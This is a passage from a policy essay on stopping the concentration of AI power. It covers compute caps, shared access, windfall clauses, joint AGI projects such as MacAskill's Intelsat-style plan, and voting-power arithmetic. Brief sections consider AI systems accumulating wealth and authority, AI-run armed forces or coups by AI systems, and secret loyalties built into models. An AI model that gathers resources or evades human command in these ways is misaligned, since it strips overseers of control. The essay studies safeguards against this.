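| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Requires approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Linked chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |

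The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, but they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main threshold by mid-2025. People could go on using those models but could not retrain them extensively. The treaty's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director-general considers safe, and some exempt projects could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

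Better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and his co-authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the cap would fail without this ban.

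They list further drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspections leak secrets. The United States would also give up its lead in AI. However, a training cap reduces concentration less than this suggests, because each country keeps the chips it has. A country with ten times as many chips as its neighbour could still run ten times as many copies of an equally capable model. An agreement aimed at concentration would also need to cap total compute.

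The draft would also give two states a great deal of power over the rest. The United States and China would form the first executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run, wherever it took place. States that did not join would lose access to significant numbers of AI chips. In the six-actor example, A and B would in effect supervise C, D, E and F. Scher and his co-authors answer that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. That is a good reason to prefer their treaty to no treaty, but it does less to justify giving only two states a veto.

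A cap that covers too few countries only delays the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that participating countries could hold outsiders back with export controls and sanctions, because so few companies can make advanced chips. He also warned that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Miotti campaigns for a ban, so he has reason to present it as feasible and urgent.

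### Shared access and the laggards' veto

Members could instead let the leader advance and require it to help the others keep up. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie call such a promise a balance of power guarantee, an assurance that AI development will not significantly change the balance among a set of major states. They describe seven ways to provide one, using chips that can prove what they have computed or block certain tasks.

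| Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Cap on training inputs | Algorithms keep improving, and a state with more compute can run more AI researchers |
| Cap on total data-centre compute | Algorithms keep improving |
| Cap on measured capability | Needs tests that developers can't cheat, and a state with more chips can still use its models more widely |
| Access to leading models for all members | Hard to enforce without a trusted third party |
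| Mutual veto over development or deployment | Precise vetoes are hard to build |
| One joint project for all frontier AI | Requires states to give up their own projects |
| Limits on the size of armed forces | AI may bring military gains without new equipment |

In the strictest form of shared access, a chip would block deployment of a newly trained model until it received confirmation that certain other states had the model too. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely enforce sharing by ordinary political means, and that the leader could charge a market price. The recipients would run the model on their own secure chips. They could use it privately and the leader could not withdraw it, but they could not copy the model off the chips or remove its safeguards.

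This would have protected foreign users in June 2026, when Washington cut off their access to Mythos and Fable. They would still be weaker than the leader, because they would have today's model but couldn't build the next one. They could also have less computing power to run it. In the six-actor example, F could run only an eighth as many copies as A.

The mutual veto gives lagging states more control. In its simplest version, AI chips need a regularly renewed licence to operate, and each bloc can disable much of the others' compute by withholding its approval. In a narrower version, each bloc can block only new kinds of training run or large new deployments. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to give lagging states bargaining power, so that a leader who wants to go ahead must first slow down or share.

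A leader has reason to refuse such a veto, since a rival could use it to extract concessions on trade or territory. Automatic rules in chips are also risky because a state that secretly found a way round them could withhold its consent from any repair. It could then become the only state free of the rules and gain the dominance that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

### What a cap and sharing would do to A's lead

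In the six-actor example, a cap that holds A to the others' growth of 30 percent a year keeps A's share at 40 percent. If the members instead let A keep growing at 60 percent a year but make it share enough to raise the others' growth to 50 percent, A's share still rises, but more slowly. It passes half when (1.6/1.5)^*t* = 1.5, which takes about 6.3 years instead of just under two. The last row of the table combines a looser cap with less sharing.

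| Terms | A's growth, others' growth (percent) | Years until A passes half | Total capacity after five years (today 100) | Years until F has A's present capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 30 | 1.95 | 642 | 7.9 |
| Cap | 30, 30 | Never | 371 | 7.9 |
| Sharing | 60, 50 | 6.3 | 875 | 5.1 |
| Some of each | 45, 40 | 11.6 | 579 | 6.2 |

After five years, the cap leaves the world with 42 percent less capacity than it would otherwise have had, and without whatever medicines, services and income that capacity would have produced. A bears all of the lost capacity directly, ending up with 149 units instead of 419. It would therefore resist a cap much more than sharing, which in this example leaves its own growth unchanged.

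Sharing has the opposite drawback of speeding everyone up, as in Burtsev's simulations. Total capacity after five years is 36 percent higher than with no agreement, and dangerous abilities spread sooner. If an actor with A's present capacity could design a biological weapon, all six could do so after 5.1 years instead of 7.9. Members could reduce this danger by sharing access to models with their safeguards in place, but recipients would then learn less about building their own.

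The combination delays A's majority longer than sharing alone, and total capacity grows slightly more slowly than with no agreement. The growth rates are invented, and sharing might slow A down if A had to spend money on it or lost customers. But the calculation suggests that a modest cap and modest sharing could work better together than a large amount of sharing alone.

The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits growth or size. A uniform limit on growth preserves today's inequality, which suits A but not F. Under a uniform limit on size, the others can catch up. For example, if nobody could exceed A's current 40 units, B would reach that level in 1.8 years and C in 4.6.

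### Shared proceeds

If members can't agree to slow the leader down or share its technology, they may still be able to claim part of its profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, and that they make this promise before any of them has much prospect of earning such profits. The share donated would rise as a firm's profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

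Their example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate owed (percent) | Firm's profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
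| 1 to 10 percent | 20 | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10 percent | 50 | $0 | $0 |

The firm would owe $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. The full report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes uses 1 percent of gross world product as an indicative threshold for a windfall. No company earns that much today, so the promise would cost signatories little or nothing for now.

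That makes it easier to get signatures early. O'Keefe and his co-authors estimate that a firm with a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits would face an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, only about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. But the expected cost rises in proportion to that chance, so a firm that put it at 20 percent would expect to pay $13 billion. The firms most likely to succeed now have much better prospects than they did in 2019.

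The clause may also make a race less dangerous. If the winnings are shared, a team loses less when a rival wins, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. With five teams, none of which knows any team's ability, including its own, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.8 would lower the probability of disaster from 60 to 50 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends a model of AI competition to include the clause. It finds that firms gain by joining in a wide range of cases, join more often when competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw once they learn one another's capabilities.

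However, the clause does little to limit concentration. A firm that gives away a tenth of its profit can still invest the rest. If A grows in proportion to the profit it keeps, giving up a tenth would reduce its growth from 60 to 54 percent, and it would pass half after 2.4 years instead of 1.95. To match the others' growth, A would have to give up half its profit, which the schedule never requires because the 50 percent rate applies only to the top band. The recipients might also spend the money on food or pensions, which would help them greatly but not make them better able to constrain A.

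O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that a voluntary clause needs only the consent of individual firms and can send money across borders, which most taxes don't. They worry that firms could escape the clause through accounting or contractual loopholes. Investors may prefer firms that have not signed, which would put more public-spirited firms at a disadvantage. A firm might also drop its commitment, as OpenAI did when it restructured in 2025 and removed the cap it had set in 2019. That cap limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with the excess going to its nonprofit parent.

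More recent proposals focus on who would receive the money. The Future of Life Institute has taken up the windfall clause in its work on new economic institutions. It is concerned that AI could destroy jobs in countries whose governments lack the tax revenue or welfare systems to respond. The UN's proposed fund for AI capacity would be more useful against concentration of power, although it would depend on pledges rather than AI profits.

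### Promises by the leader

Leaders would rather promise to use their power well than give any of it up. Aarne and Petrie call such a promise a sovereignty guarantee. Under one version, a leading state keeps advancing but agrees not to develop anything that would defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. They point out that laggards who accept this may be too far behind to catch up by the time an unforeseen threat appears. Laggards may therefore do better to demand a balance of power while they still have leverage.

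Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether rivals would believe such a promise from the United States. They want to prevent a war in which a rival attacks because it expects America to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to destroy the rival's sovereignty. They identify two obstacles. Powerful AI could make the rewards of breaking the promise so large that penalties that look severe today would become trivial. A state's intentions can also change, either because new leaders take office or because gaining great power changes the existing ones.

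Costly gestures don't solve this. Suppose A would gain 10 from dominating the others, as in the earlier example. If A first spends 4 to show goodwill, that money is gone whatever A does later, so domination is still worth 10 more than restraint. Even if A planned to dominate, it would spend the 4 to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. If A instead deposits 4 that it forfeits only by breaking its promise, the advantage of domination falls to 6. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the deposit exceeds 10, or 100 if the gain from domination later grows to that amount.

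Patell and Guest suggest that America begin with measures that need no new technology:

- Diplomats could repeat and explain the commitment, though words alone cost nothing.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave, though training doesn't reliably make models comply.
- The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, limit the secrecy around AI-derived weapons and require more approval from Congress before any attack.

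Even legal limits would need careful drafting. One past bill on war powers applied to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not cover an AI-led first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

Patell and Guest also consider more speculative measures. America could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, where the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its word. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Or it could accept a mechanism that automatically cuts power to its military data centres if it strikes first. But a powerful enough state might take its chips back by force or build other weapons without the restrictions, and a false alarm could disable its defences. Patell and Guest think America is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

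They conclude that credibility would be hard to achieve if rivals were certain that America would gain decisive power and wanted to use it against them. They are more optimistic about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure of both. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that such power is possible, a 50 percent chance that America would then get it, and a 40 percent chance that America would then abuse it. The overall risk is 10 percent. If restraint measures lower the chance of abuse to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 7.5 percent, which would prevent an attack by a rival that would strike only if the risk were above 8 percent. If the rival were certain that such power was possible and that America would get it, the same measures would lower the overall risk from 40 to 30 percent, still above the threshold.

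This is a reasonable case for restraint as a way to avoid war. But restraint is a poor substitute for limits on concentration, because the leader would still have the power to break its promise. Most of the measures also bind governments, so they would not constrain a company that became more powerful than its own government.

### Limits on what AI systems may own or decide

Caps and sharing are also poorly suited to preventing AI systems themselves from gradually accumulating resources and authority. The treaty that Scher et al. propose would restrict the training of new models but still let people put existing ones in charge of companies or ministries.

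AI systems generally can't own property, because the law doesn't treat them as persons. But a company can own property and let an AI system make all its decisions, so a useful limit would cover control as well as ownership. It could restrict how much money an AI system may commit without human approval, or require a named person who can remove the system and reverse its decisions. Governments could also reserve some decisions for people, such as the use of force, senior appointments and the choice of which AI systems to use.

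Military AI is the most pressing case. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems controls the country. They suggest that guarantees built into the hardware could help keep such forces under democratic, civilian command. This would protect against a coup by officials or a developer, and against the AI systems themselves.

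These limits would reduce the speed and savings that make AI attractive. They could also become a formality. An official who approves 480 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, too little to exercise much judgment.

A limit in one country also gives businesses a reason to move abroad. If a business earns 15 percent a year under AI management and 10 percent under human management, it gains by moving whenever the move costs less than the difference. The country it moves to gains tax revenue, and so has a reason to stay out of any agreement. The Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026) provides a rough comparison. Oil, gas and mining companies declare about 12 cents of each dollar of profit in low-tax jurisdictions, and about 20 cents of each additional dollar during commodity booms, even though mines can't move. These figures show where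 companies report profits, not where they make decisions, but an AI-run business is even less tied to one place. A national tax on AI windfalls would face the same problem.

Partial bans would achieve little even if no one relocated. In the earlier example, AI-run enterprises come to control half of all assets after about 21.5 years. If a ban eliminated half of these enterprises at once and the rest kept growing elsewhere at the same rate, they would reach that share only about three years later. A country can reduce the incentive to relocate by applying its rule to everyone who does business there, wherever they are registered. It could, for example, refuse land, licences and bank accounts to any company without a responsible human manager.

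### Matching the terms to the danger

The parties to an agreement may fear different holders of power, and a term that restrains one holder can strengthen another. For instance, sharing models widely reduces a leading state's advantage but may make more governments depend on the same AI systems.

| Concentration feared | Most suitable terms | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| One state outgrows the others | Cap on total compute, with some shared access | Secret progress and better algorithms |
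| A state abuses a lead it already has | Forfeitable deposits and limits on weapons | The state may become strong enough to ignore both |
| Two leading states control everyone else | Veto or council seats for other states | Deadlock and unrelated demands |
| One firm outgrows its rivals and governments | Cap on the firm's compute and a duty to give others access, with a windfall clause to spread the gains | Relocation and hidden profits |
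| A few people control a state's AI systems | Divided command and legislative oversight | Secret loyalties built into the systems |
| AI systems accumulate wealth or authority | Limits on their holdings and decisions reserved for people | Approval becomes a formality |

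## Setting up a joint project or authority

Caps, vetoes and duties to share need an institution to apply them. Its founders have to decide whether it will set rules for separate developers or own and run the development itself.

A rule-setting body would license large training runs and inspect data centres, while companies and states continued to build their own models. It would cost little, preserve competition and hold limited power itself. But developers would still compete for the same prize. In Gan's model of three laboratories, that competition explained most of their unwillingness to delay, and licensing would not weaken it.

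If a joint body owned AI development, its members would share the proceeds and have less reason to race one another. Breaches would also be easier to recognise if only the joint project could train models above a certain size, because any such training elsewhere would break the agreement, whatever its purpose. The drawback is that members put their money, chips and secrets in one place, and whoever controls that place may be able to control them all.

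### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it expected others to build them eventually. That June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make material for bombs, and would license safer uses to states.

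The idea came from an American report earlier that year, by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group doubted that inspectors alone could stop a state from diverting material from a power plant to a bomb. Under international ownership, inspectors would no longer have to judge a state's intentions, because any state that ran such a plant itself would be in violation.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and reveal its uranium deposits while the United States was still the only nuclear power. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls. The United States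 would then have lost its monopoly before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment for a breach. The Soviet Union refused because it expected most members to side with Washington. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

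Historians still disagree about whether better terms would have worked, since the Soviet Union was already developing its own bomb. Smaller steps might at least have reduced the risk of going first. A side that gives up ten units of advantage before the other does anything risks all ten, whereas two sides that alternate in one-unit steps each risk only one at a time. This approach suits computing power fairly well, because members can place data centres under joint control one by one, but it does not suit trained models, because a leader that secretly keeps a copy has given up nothing.

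### Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system, shows that a technological leader may accept joint ownership. The United States could have built the system alone, but in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other countries. Two years later, governments signed an interim agreement.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members and their quotas. Each member's quota set its contribution, ownership share and votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75 and Vatican City 0.05.

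Most decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Britain and Canada together had 12.15 votes, and France and Germany had 12.2, so neither pair was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so among the original members the United States needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions fell to 8.5, which those three countries could meet, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

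The American share of Intelsat fell in two stages. New members reduced everyone's quota, but the initial agreement limited their combined share to 17 percent, so the American share, initially 61 percent, stayed above half (61 × 0.83 = 50.6). A permanent agreement then capped the American share at 40 percent from 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). COMSAT also lost management of the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

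Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), every country got one vote in an assembly that decided substantive matters by a two-thirds majority. The assembly dealt mainly with general policy and amendments, while a board with weighted votes ran the business.

The United States and its allies both gained from Intelsat. The United States got global coverage by 1969 and a system that served developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The likely alternative was a private AT&T network that would have served mainly rich countries. A rival Soviet system began in 1971 but remained small. America's allies lacked the technology to build their own system. Through Intelsat they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free use of inventions made under its contracts, and a say in how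 it ran. When their bids were as good as others', they also got contracts roughly in proportion to their quotas. COMSAT (1978) counted more than 100 members, up from 11 at the start.

Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had at first been "very much a creature of the United States". The United States agreed to renegotiate later because it wanted a quick start and expected its technological lead to shrink. A leader in AI with a compounding advantage would expect its lead to grow, and would have much less reason to keep a promise to give up control later. Satellites also had less military importance than advanced AI might have, so sharing them was less dangerous.

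Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law of 1962 to the interim agreement. That was fast, and the United States was dealing with a small group of allies in a weak negotiating position. If an AI project in the six-actor example took as long, it would open at about the time the other actors could no longer outweigh A.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a plan to apply the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. MacAskill calls the plan tentative, expects many of its details to be wrong, and doesn't currently intend to develop it further.

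The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China might be more willing to join later.

| Holder | Equity (percent) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
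| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 | Not clear for non-members |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions would include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run it) and choosing what values to train into it.

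The project would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI development. It would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would be otherwise. Members would need its approval for any other training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the main limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. MacAskill accepts that this might bring AGI sooner. He thinks a large lead over competitors would be worth it, because the lead would let the project stop for a few months when development became dangerous.

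Countries could also benefit without joining. If they stopped training frontier models, they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent of equity. The project would divide half of that 10 percent equally among countries and the other half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 percent from the equal half, which would give it little control but might be worth a lot of money. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

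Several provisions would protect the other founders from the United States. Half of the data centres would be outside American territory, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder part of the key, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

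These protections are weakest while a model is running, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Secure chips can make copying difficult, but the state that controls the building can try to defeat them. The United States would also host half the data centres. If it disabled the kill switches there, the founders might not get another chance to stop it.

The main objection is that the project would strengthen the actor it is supposed to restrain. MacAskill acknowledges that it would let the United States entrench its dominance, which he accepts because he doubts that Washington would agree to anything less. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the bargain as giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions. In the six-actor example, A would enter with 40 percent of capacity and then hold 52 percent of the votes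 in a monopoly.

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if AGI quickly led to AI far beyond human ability. They would rather have several democracies in charge of that project than one, which they see as the realistic alternative. In a simple calculation, they give each democratic leader a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

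That figure assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent. If a shared crisis had a 5 percent chance of turning all four at once, the risk would be slightly above 5 percent. The calculation also applies only to decisions that need four leaders to agree. The United States alone could make any decision that required a simple majority, so the risk for those decisions would still be 20 percent.

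### Shares in private developers

Open global investment, a model first proposed in 2025, is an alternative to a joint project. One or more private companies develop AGI under the laws of the country where they are based, and governments, pension funds and individuals around the world buy their shares. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

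A joint project set up as a public company would be much easier to start than a treaty organisation. Several big AI companies already have public shareholders, courts have long experience with property rights, and investors would provide most of the money. Anyone with savings could buy shares, whereas a purely American government project would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people from ownership. Rivals who expected to profit from the company's success might also have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

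However, investors can own most of a company's shares without controlling it. Suppose a company gives its founders 1 percent of the shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and sells the other 99 percent with one vote per share. The founders then have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent. Poor countries could afford few shares of any kind, though a charity or an international fund could hold some on their behalf.

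The model also depends on the host government keeping its promise when it would gain most from breaking it. Once the company had made its host the most powerful state in the world, foreign shareholders would have legal recourse only if that state still obeyed its courts. Supporters suggest placing some data centres abroad and giving other countries a shared ability to shut them down. These measures would make the company more like MacAskill's project, with the same weaknesses.

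| Design | Who develops the most advanced AI | What other states get | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting body | Separate companies and states | Common limits and inspections | Developers still compete for the prize |
| Joint project | One body that its members own | Equity and votes on major decisions | It creates a monopoly that the leading member may dominate |
| Open global investment | Private companies | Shares, profits and some votes | The host government can take control |

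### Why vote shares mislead

A state's share of the votes in a joint body can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose four members have 52, 20, 15 and 13 votes. Under a simple majority, the member with 52 decides alone, and the other 48 votes cannot change the result.

If four members have 52, 20, 15 and 13 votes and decisions need 67, the largest member can block anything, because the others have only 48 votes between them. To pass a decision, it needs the support of the member with 20 votes or the member with 15. With only the member with 13, it reaches 65, and if either of the others joins them, the decision would pass even without those 13 votes. The member with 13 votes therefore never affects the outcome, even though it has almost as many votes as the member with 15.

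The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's support is decisive. It is calculated from all the combinations of members with enough votes to pass a decision. For each member, the index counts the combinations in which that member is critical, meaning that the decision would fail if the member withdrew.

| Winning combination | Total votes | Critical members |
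|---|---|---|
| 52, 20 | 72 | 52 and 20 |
| 52, 15 | 67 | 52 and 15 |
| 52, 20, 15 | 87 | 52 |
| 52, 20, 13 | 85 | 52 and 20 |
| 52, 15, 13 | 80 | 52 and 15 |
| All four | 100 | 52 |

The largest member is critical six times, the members with 20 and 15 votes twice each, and the member with 13 never. Dividing by the total of ten gives 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent. Different thresholds give very different results for the same votes:

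| Votes needed | 52 votes | 20 votes | 15 votes | 13 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 67 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 75 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 88 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the six-actor example, suppose each actor has votes in proportion to its capacity.

| Actor | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 40 | 25 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
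| Banzhaf index, 51 votes needed | 50 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Banzhaf index, 67 votes needed | 42.9 | 28.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Under a simple majority, B is decisive no more often than C, which has less than half as many votes. Raising the threshold to 67 takes some influence from A and a little from each of C, D, E and F, and all of it goes to B. Small members who ask for a supermajority may therefore protect only B, the second-largest member.

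The index treats every combination as equally likely, but they rarely are. If C always votes with A, B has less influence than its index implies. The index also leaves out who sets the agenda and what a member can do outside the meeting, such as withholding a chip component.

Under MacAskill's plan, whether the United States could reach a two-thirds threshold alone depends on which shares count. Before any outsider bought equity, the founders would have 67 percent of it between them, and the United States would have 52 of those 67 points, or 78 percent. If only the founders' shares counted, it could therefore reach two thirds alone. It could also do so later if companies, which don't get votes, bought all of the remaining 23 percent. The United States would then have 52 of at most 77 voting points, or at least 67.5 percent.

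The main proposal requires six of the nine founders to agree, which would still protect the others. But the draft treaty at the end of the same paper requires only two thirds of the votes, so an ally that signed it as written might have no say in major decisions.

### Restraining the body itself

A joint body that nobody can restrain is itself a concentration of power. One reader commented on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay that their project would be a single point of failure, and argued for a system that could survive many failures at once.

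Intelsat is a mild example of how a joint body can protect its own position. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), an American government audit, found that many of Intelsat's member organisations were also the regulators who decided which satellite companies could enter their countries' markets. Rival companies had to consult Intelsat to ensure that they would not cause it significant economic harm. The United States did not allow American competitors until 1984, 15 years after the system achieved global coverage, and it was still lifting restrictions on them in 1996. A later U.S. Senate report argued that no competitor should keep the advantages of an intergovernmental structure, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

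MacAskill's project would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would develop AI and also decide who else could. Its founders could set up a separate body, with its own staff and judges, to license AI training outside the project. This would slow decisions that needed both organisations, but it would make it harder for the project to use safety rules to exclude competitors.

**Divided control of weights** prevents one member from taking the model for itself. How much it slows the project down depends on how many members have to cooperate. Suppose each of nine founders has a 90 percent chance of being available and willing to unlock a model on a given day. They could unlock it on only 39 percent of days if all nine had to take part, but on 99 percent if six were enough. However, any six could then also misuse the model together, and in MacAskill's plan the six need not include the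 United States.

Kill switches carry the opposite risk, that one member might use them by mistake or as blackmail. If each of nine founding governments has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly pressing a switch that works alone, the project will suffer a wrongful shutdown in about 17 percent of years. If three governments have to press together and their errors are independent, this falls to 0.06 percent. In an emergency, however, the project would keep running until three governments agreed to stop it.

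**Supermajorities** make abuse harder, but they also delay decisions. GAO reports that many Intelsat members thought the need for consensus prevented the organisation from responding quickly to changing markets. Intelsat relaxed its voting rule after 60 days, but even that delay would take up about a twelfth of the time before A passes half in the six-actor example.

A project can usually wait 60 days to deploy a new model, but it may not be able to wait 60 days to shut down a dangerous one. The founders could therefore let a minority, such as three of nine members, order a short pause, while requiring six to deploy a model or release its weights. They would have to limit how often the same minority could order a pause, or three members could stop the project indefinitely.

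MacAskill's draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcement. Members other than the United States have at most 48 percent, so the United States could block any action against itself. The same veto problem divided negotiators on international control of atomic energy in 1946. Excluding the accused member from the vote would remove the veto, but the United States might then refuse to join.

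**Expiry dates** let members correct terms they accepted in a hurry. MacAskill's interim arrangement would give way to a permanent one within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. An expiry date slows work only a little at first, though members may put off large investments as it approaches.

The rule for what happens after a missed deadline matters more than the date. Intelsat's members aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970 but took until February 1973, and the interim terms, which favoured the United States, continued until then. If the old terms carry over automatically, the member who benefits from them has a reason to stall. If they lapse, everyone is free to race again, which also suits the leader. One possible compromise is to let the project keep running its existing models after the deadline but not train new ones. Five years may also be too long, since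 in the six-actor example A would have well over half of all capacity by then.

**Courts** could protect a small member that is always outvoted. Intelsat's interim agreement called for an impartial tribunal to settle legal disputes, but the agreement creating the tribunal opened for signature only in June 1965 and was not yet in force when Britain published the text in 1966. MacAskill's draft includes an expert committee to decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived, but no court to judge the project itself.

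A court that took six months to decide a case would give A time to gain another 11 percent on the others' combined capacity. Judges could limit this gain by ordering a temporary halt within days and hearing the full case later. They would need technical staff who could read the project's records, and somebody would still have to enforce the ruling.

**Exit rights** limit what a body can demand of its members. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice after paying what they owed, and one did so in 1976, according to the United Nations (1981). But the right to leave an AI monopoly would be of little use to a country that couldn't get advanced AI elsewhere. To have a real option to leave, smaller members would have to keep some of their own chips and engineers. The joint project would then have fewer resources and a smaller lead over outsiders, which would leave it less time to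 stop if it needed to.

A right to leave is more useful and more dangerous when the leading member holds it. The United States could take part until the project had solved the hardest problems, then leave with the knowledge and the data centres on its territory. The founders could require a departing member to give up its equity and its part of the key, and could ask larger members for longer notice. These conditions would bind the United States only while the other members could still withhold something it needed.

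## Coordinating firms without creating a cartel

Private companies develop most of the advanced AI, so they could slow its development without waiting for a treaty or a joint project. But under competition law, an agreement among rivals to hold back their products is a cartel.

Suppose two AI developers each earn $10 billion a year from subscriptions and spend $4 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep customers from switching to the other. If both agree to release nothing new for a year, each saves $4 billion without losing customers to the other. They gain even if AI poses no danger, while subscribers keep paying for a product that no longer improves. If new models could cause a disaster, the same agreement protects everyone. The firms' willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous their technology is, and an authority deciding whether to allow the agreement has to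 look at its terms.

### What the law prohibits

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal per se and accept hardly any justification for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A pact to slow the development of AI capabilities could count as a limit on output, but a court would view a pact to fund safety research jointly very differently if each firm remained free to set its own timetable.

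Safety is a weaker defence against antitrust charges than it may seem. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that a defence can't rest on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI firms that justified an agreement by saying competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

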